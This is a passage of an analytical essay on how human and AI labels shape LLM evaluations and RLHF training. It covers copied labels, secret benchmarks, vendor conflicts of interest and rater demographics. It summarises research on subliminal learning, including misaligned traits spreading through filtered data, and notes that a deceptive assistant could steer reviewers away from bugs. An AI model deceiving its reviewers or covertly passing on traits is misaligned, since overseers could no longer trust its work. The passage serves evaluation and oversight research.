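*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to leaderboards that use earlier votes to choose which models people compare next. In simulations, it cut costs by up to 53%. The paper also proves that unless the AI judge is perfect, the platform has to keep choosing some comparisons at random, so AI judges can't fully replace human voters. The extra precision would help leaderboards because their rankings can be very uncertain. On the voting site Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October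 2026, for example, the data were consistent with any rank from 1 to 29 for the top model.

Some evaluators need a reliable label for every item, not just a reliable average. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a method for this. Experts label a random sample, and the evaluator uses it to work out how many of an AI model's most confident labels to keep without exceeding a chosen error rate. Experts then label the remaining items.

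### What copied labels do to a score

Both methods fail if the human labels don't come from humans. Suppose 20% of the labels in the sample are copies of the judge's verdicts. The copies show no gap between human and judge, so the average gap shrinks from 10 points to 8 and the estimate becomes 52% instead of 50%. This bias equals the copied share multiplied by the judge's own bias, and buying more labels doesn't reduce it. With 22,500 labels, the standard error would be about 0.2 points, and the evaluator would be very confident in a result that was 2 points too high.

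If the evaluator dropped the AI judge and averaged only the human labels, the copied fifth would still raise the result to 52%. Copying also undermines the guarantee that Candès and colleagues offer. If 6% of the model's confident labels are wrong, a large sample in which 20% of the human labels are copied from the model would show an error rate of only 4.8%, which would pass a 5% limit.

An evaluator can catch the crudest copying by counting how often each grader disagrees with the judge. In the example, an honest grader disagrees on 10% of answers, so the chance of agreeing on 50 in a row is only 0.5%. This check would miss a grader who copied a different chatbot or copied only some verdicts.

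Supervision is more reliable, and evaluators can often afford it because they need few labels. If experts take an hour per answer and charge $100, 225 labels cost $22,500, and supervised seats at $25 an hour add $5,625. The total is less than half the $62,500 that 625 unsupervised labels would cost. With a better AI judge, an evaluator can therefore buy less human work and spend more on verifying each label.

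### The value of secret questions

Secrecy makes test questions valuable regardless of who wrote them. A model that would otherwise score 60% will score 64% if 10% of the questions leak and it has memorised the answers. A secret question that a model wrote and an expert checked can therefore be more useful than a well-known question written by a Nobel laureate. OpenAI published only 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks. Artificial Analysis also runs private tests, including 120 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey and 132 from the coding company Cognition.

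However, secrecy makes errors harder to find. Zhai and colleagues could correct Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public. A buyer of a secret test has to trust the seller that the questions are correct and were written by people, unless an independent auditor can see them. Each use also makes a test less secret, because an evaluator testing a commercial model usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to train on them.

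### Selling both training data and tests

Several companies that sell training data also build tests. Artificial Analysis runs versions of tests from Mercor, Surge AI and Handshake AI. Foody writes that Mercor's work for AI labs and for other companies draws on "the same expert network, evaluation methods, and post-training infrastructure". Mercor's website lists "off-the-shelf data" alongside its APEX tests.

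A company that employs thousands of experts is well placed to write good tests. But it can also profit by publishing a test that exposes a weakness in models and then selling the data to fix it. Doing both can distort scores even if no test question leaks. If the experts who wrote the test also write training tasks in the same format and with the same grading rules, a customer's model may improve more on the test than on similar work elsewhere.

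Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 tests, including Mercor's own, with the work Americans do. It concludes that the tests barely cover, or miss entirely, the tasks that fill 90% of working time. This finding favors Mercor's business, because the company sells tests. Mercor acknowledges that its list of tests is incomplete, which makes coverage look lower than it is. Outsiders can't fully check the map, because it uses hidden questions from Mercor's tests. An AI judge matched the questions to tasks, and human experts checked the matches only for Mercor's tests.

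AI developers have a similar conflict of interest when they test their own models. OpenAI built GDPval and reported that a rival's model did best, which is some evidence that OpenAI was honest.

When an outside organisation runs a test, the seller can't misreport the scores, but it can still sell training data that closely resembles the test. The seller could reduce this conflict of interest by keeping test authors off training projects and disclosing which of the developers it tests also buy its data. A buyer could check a model on a similar test from an unrelated company. A much lower score there would suggest that the model had learned to do well specifically on the first test.

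## What it means for alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend. Nobody can write down in advance how an assistant should answer every request, so developers partly teach it from records of which answers people judged to be better. If some of those judgments came from a chatbot, the developer unknowingly trains its model towards the chatbot's preferences. This changes how the model behaves, whereas using such judgments in a test would produce a wrong score.

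*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) outlines the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. If the reward model scores answer A at *a* and answer B at *b*, it predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability *σ*(*a* − *b*), using the same function *σ* as direct preference optimization. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

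### When a chatbot supplies some of the labels

Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer (A) to a long one (B), but a certain chatbot prefers the short answer only 20% of the time. If 30% of the labels secretly come from the chatbot, the measured preference for A is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

In this example, most people prefer answer A, but most of the labels favour B, the longer answer, because a chatbot supplied some of them. Labels from people alone would have given A a score 0.41 higher than B's. The contaminated labels give A a score 0.08 lower than B's, so training pushes the assistant towards long answers. The majority switches to B once the chatbot supplies more than a quarter of the labels.

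As with copied labels in a test, more data makes the developer more confident in the wrong result. With 101 labels, the chance that B wins is about 66%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.99%. Careless raters do less damage, because if the hidden 30% had come from people clicking at random, the measured preference for A would have been 57%, and a large sample would still have favoured A.

A developer who knew both the chatbot's share and its preferences could calculate the true figure, since (48 − 6)/0.7 is 60, but developers usually don't know the share. The developer could instead collect 400 labels under supervision, which would measure the preference to within about 5 percentage points, enough to tell 60% from 48%. It would have to repeat this for each kind of choice it cares about, so the method suits checking for a few suspected biases, such as a preference for long answers. Where the chatbot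 and the public agree, copying wastes the developer's money but doesn't change what the model learns.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also pass on traits that nobody could find by reading the data. In the best-known case, *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to owls. They then trained a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that, for traits to spread in these experiments, the model that generated the data and the model trained on it had to share a base model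 or behave very similarly.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared base isn't necessary but makes a large difference. They trained small student models on numbers generated by teacher models with a favourite animal. The table shows how many students came to prefer that animal more strongly than any comparison student did. The comparison students were trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

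| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA saves computation by training only a small set of added parameters. In their experiments the effect vanished when they trained the whole model, and usually when they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the prompt used in training and in 13% without it. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained a whole model, though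 a much smaller one. Removing the prompt may also hide a trait without erasing it. Vo and colleagues passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models, and mentions of owls fell from 56% of answers in the first generation to 21% in the tenth. Without the usual prompt, the last generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still showed the trait.

Two further experiments tested preference labels. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral model write number sequences and a judge with a favourite animal choose between them. Training on the choices moved the neutral model towards that animal, and reversing the labels moved it away. However, the researchers picked the pairs that best revealed the judge's bias, which an ordinary rater's chatbot would not do. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*,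 used a judge's ordinary scores and found transfer in 17 of 46 valid set-ups. The effects were small. In one case, using a judge that favoured jerboas instead of badgers raised the relative likelihood of the word "jerboa" by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

A model can also pass on a trait by choosing which data to include. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how researchers selected 25,000 of 740,000 existing preference pairs using scores from a small model told to be extremely sycophantic. Training on those pairs made other models more sycophantic, including ones unlike the scoring model. A supplier could pass on a trait this way by accident if it used a model to filter human-labelled data, even though every label would still be correctly certified as human. The paper also offers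 some protection: a method that recovers a description of the hidden trait from the data.

AI-assisted text carries a similar risk. Gisler and colleagues had a model with a preference for dolphins paraphrase sentences that had nothing to do with animals, then discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training on the rest raised a student's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points. Paraphrases of sentences insulting dolphins raised it by 18. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried, and teacher and student were again the same model. Still, someone who asks a chatbot to smooth a paragraph may also add traces of the chatbot's preferences, which a model trained on that text could pick up.

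A buyer of labels faces the greatest risk from hidden traits when raters secretly copy from a chatbot closely related to the model in training. A contractor on an OpenAI project who copies from ChatGPT creates no legal trouble with a rival, but is probably more likely to pass on a hidden trait than one who copies from Claude. The experiments used strong, deliberately planted traits, and none measured what a chatbot passes on when raters copy from it in ordinary work. The chatbot's plain preferences, such as for long answers or its own style, are probably a larger problem than its hidden traits.

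### Narrower style and opinion

Models that learn from other models may also become less varied. Human answers, like human web text, use a wider vocabulary than machine-written ones, though *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found only a small difference in the variety of meanings. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that different companies' models increasingly resemble one another and that training on synthetic text worsens this. The narrowing is milder than model collapse and can happen without many generations of models training on earlier models' output. Human labels don't fully prevent it. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites studies in which models expressed a smaller range of ideas after alignment training, though other work found that aligned models can do better than untuned ones when quality is counted as well as variety.

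Models' opinions narrow as well as their style. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone after a loss. The researchers placed people and 21 language models on the same two scales of values. The models' answers in English clustered towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of people's scores fell in the region the models covered.

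Even honest raters can only choose among the answers they are shown, and models usually write those answers. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers from a model, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer with traditional values. A religious rater shown four secular answers has to pick one, and the developer records a preference for secular advice. Asking the model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%. That change costs almost nothing and may help religious users more than verifying that raters are human.

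### What human raters get wrong

Human judgment is also a flawed target. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of existing preference data in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views. A model trained on such labels learns to flatter. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) cites other work in which raters gave too little weight to factual errors and were swayed by an assertive tone. If A in the earlier example flatters the user and B corrects a mistake, the hidden chatbot labels improve the assistant, although the developer would still be wrong about what people prefer.

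Raters may also judge differently when they are tired or distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that strain shared by a whole workforce could push labels in the same direction, so checks based on agreement between raters would miss the shift. Most public evidence of such strain comes from content moderation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is still an open question whether repetitive labelling changes a rater's preferences. Some raters also answer at random or choose the worst answer on purpose.

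Even careful raters often disagree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed a collection in which two screened experts gave different verdicts on about half of the items. When Banerjee and colleagues checked their AI judge on summaries, it agreed with the two human checkers 78% and 66% of the time, while the checkers agreed with each other only 60% of the time. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that people's agreement on the emotional depth of stories was close to chance, and points out that a different group could easily have produced a different majority. The AI judges in that study had more consistent preferences, but were strongly biased towards stories from reasoning models.

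### Written principles instead of raters

A developer can replace many human labels with AI feedback by giving a model two answers and a written principle, then asking which answer follows the principle better. Anthropic has trained its Claude models this way for years, using a list of principles it calls a constitution. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI companies disclose, Anthropic wanted to state its values instead of leaving them implicit in raters' choices.

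The method works well enough for widely used commercial products, and Banerjee and colleagues' cheap AI labels produced better summaries than any amount of human data they could test. Outsiders can also read the principles and object to them, which they can't do with a set of clicks. If the company changes a principle, it can relabel everything overnight. The human contribution shrinks to a few pages that named people wrote or approved, and the origin of those pages is easy to establish. This would leave little demand for millions of certified labels.

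Anthropic still pays people, though. It confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review, Cox reports, so Claude's success can't show how well principles would work without it. A model may also misread a principle, and only people can confirm that it understood what they meant. Raters who secretly use chatbots also give the developer AI judgments. AI feedback differs from this kind of fraud mainly in that the developer chose the judge, knows its instructions and can test it for bias.

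### Whose preferences the labels record

A certificate of human origin doesn't show which humans did the judging. Suppose younger users prefer A 45% of the time and older users 75%, and the two groups are equally large. The overall preference is 60%. If 90% of the raters are young, the measured figure is

0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 75% = 48%

That is the same error as before, although every label is honest.

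Real groups of people rank models differently. Petrova and colleagues, who work for Prolific, had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic ones. One model from the French company Mistral ranked second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. The results also suggest that ordinary ratings provide little information about safety. When asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, people declared a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall.

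Paid raters are rarely a cross-section of the public. *Decoding Alignment* collected what AI companies have published about theirs. OpenAI employed about 40 raters for its 2022 model InstructGPT. About 53% were from Southeast Asia and 17% from the United States, and three-quarters were under 35. OpenAI chose them partly because their judgments matched those of its own researchers. Anthropic's raters that year were all in the United States, 68% were White, and more than 70% had a degree. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about its later models, and Anthropic has published only general descriptions of the platforms it hires through.

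Academic researchers often leave out similar details. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026) examined 2,667 labelling tasks in papers on language technology. The papers explained how labellers were recruited in 90% of cases, but described their training in only 19% and their language skills in 24%.

Annotators' expertise matters as well as their background. Among items where both experts agreed with each other and both crowd workers did too, Jha found that the two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2%. This didn't change the ranking of the six models in the collection, but Jha estimates that switching groups would almost certainly reorder a list of twenty. Training is more exposed to these disagreements than rankings are, because it uses every label separately.

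Many labels record the company's values more than either group's. Internal documents that Cox saw show OpenAI's contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human. A rater who follows such a guide will sometimes mark down an answer they like. A buyer of this kind of work mostly needs the rules applied correctly, and a well-instructed model might do that better than a tired person.

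AI judges aren't neutral between groups either. All three that Jha tested agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models generally agree better with the majority verdict than with individual people, and warns that a majority can override a reasonable minority reading. Standard tests may not catch this. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a way to decide whether an AI judge can stand in for human raters. In its simulations, a judge that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. *AltRA-Test* recommends a different version of the test to represent both views. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), AI judges also agree with one another more than people do. Replacing people with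 models on contested subjects such as hate speech can therefore remove real disagreement from the data.

### Judging work with an AI's help

Banning AI assistance makes sense when a label is meant to record a person's taste, because people don't need AI to know which of two answers they prefer. The case for a ban is much weaker when the rater must judge whether long or difficult work is correct. Magistrali and colleagues observe that developers increasingly rely on AI judges because models are starting to produce work that people can't reliably assess alone.

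Suppose a model writes a program with 100 subtle bugs, of which a reviewer working alone would find 30 and an AI assistant would find 60. If each is no more likely to find a bug that the other finds, together they would find 1 − 0.7 × 0.4, or 72%. If reviewers were banned from using AI, the developer would train its model on a purely human verdict that missed 70 bugs.

The benefit depends on which assistant the reviewer uses. A copy of the model that wrote the program may miss its own mistakes. If it found only 20 of the bugs, the total would fall to 44%. A deceptive model would be worse, because it could deliberately steer the reviewer away from certain bugs.

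Assistance also makes reviewers less independent of one another. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) cites evidence that AI help can improve individual pieces of writing while making different people's work more alike. Five reviewers who read the same AI critique may all overlook whatever it left out. A supplier could give them critiques from different models, or have each reviewer record a verdict before seeing any critique. Comparing the verdicts before and after would show how much the assistant changed them, and the unaided verdicts would still be available if the assistant proved biased.

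### What a certificate should attest

For difficult judgments, a certificate should disclose how AI was used rather than promise that it wasn't. It would be more useful to know which model and version the reviewer used, what instructions the model was given, and whether the reviewer saw the model's opinion before deciding. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend similar disclosure when researchers use models as labellers. They disclose that they extracted their own data with a version of Gemini, after checking that it agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with one another.

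The certificate should also identify, at least to the certifier, an accountable person who read the material, made the final decision and can defend it later. A certifier could test this by asking raters to explain a random 2% of their decisions. At $15 an hour and five minutes per explanation, this would add 2.5 cents to the average cost of a label. Raters would have to give their explanations live, because someone who copied a verdict could also get an explanation from a chatbot.

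Details of the rater pool belong there too, including the guidelines and whether a model selected the items. Jha recommends keeping each rater's labels separate. A buyer who learns that 90% of the raters were young can then reweight the labels, but not if the supplier has merged them into majority votes.

The assisting model's independence from the model in training is the hardest claim to certify. A supplier can promise that the two are different models and don't share a base model. Kim and Choi's failure to detect transfer between model families suggests that this would help, but the sycophancy that spread through selected preference pairs shows that it isn't a guarantee. Even models from different companies may not be independent, because models train on one another's outputs and share many preferences. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people react to advertising in chatbot answers,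 a majority vote of eight AI judges matched people's choices only about half the time and did worse than a single small judge trained on human preferences. A certifier would therefore have to measure how often the assistant and the model in training make the same mistakes, using a set of answers that people have carefully checked.
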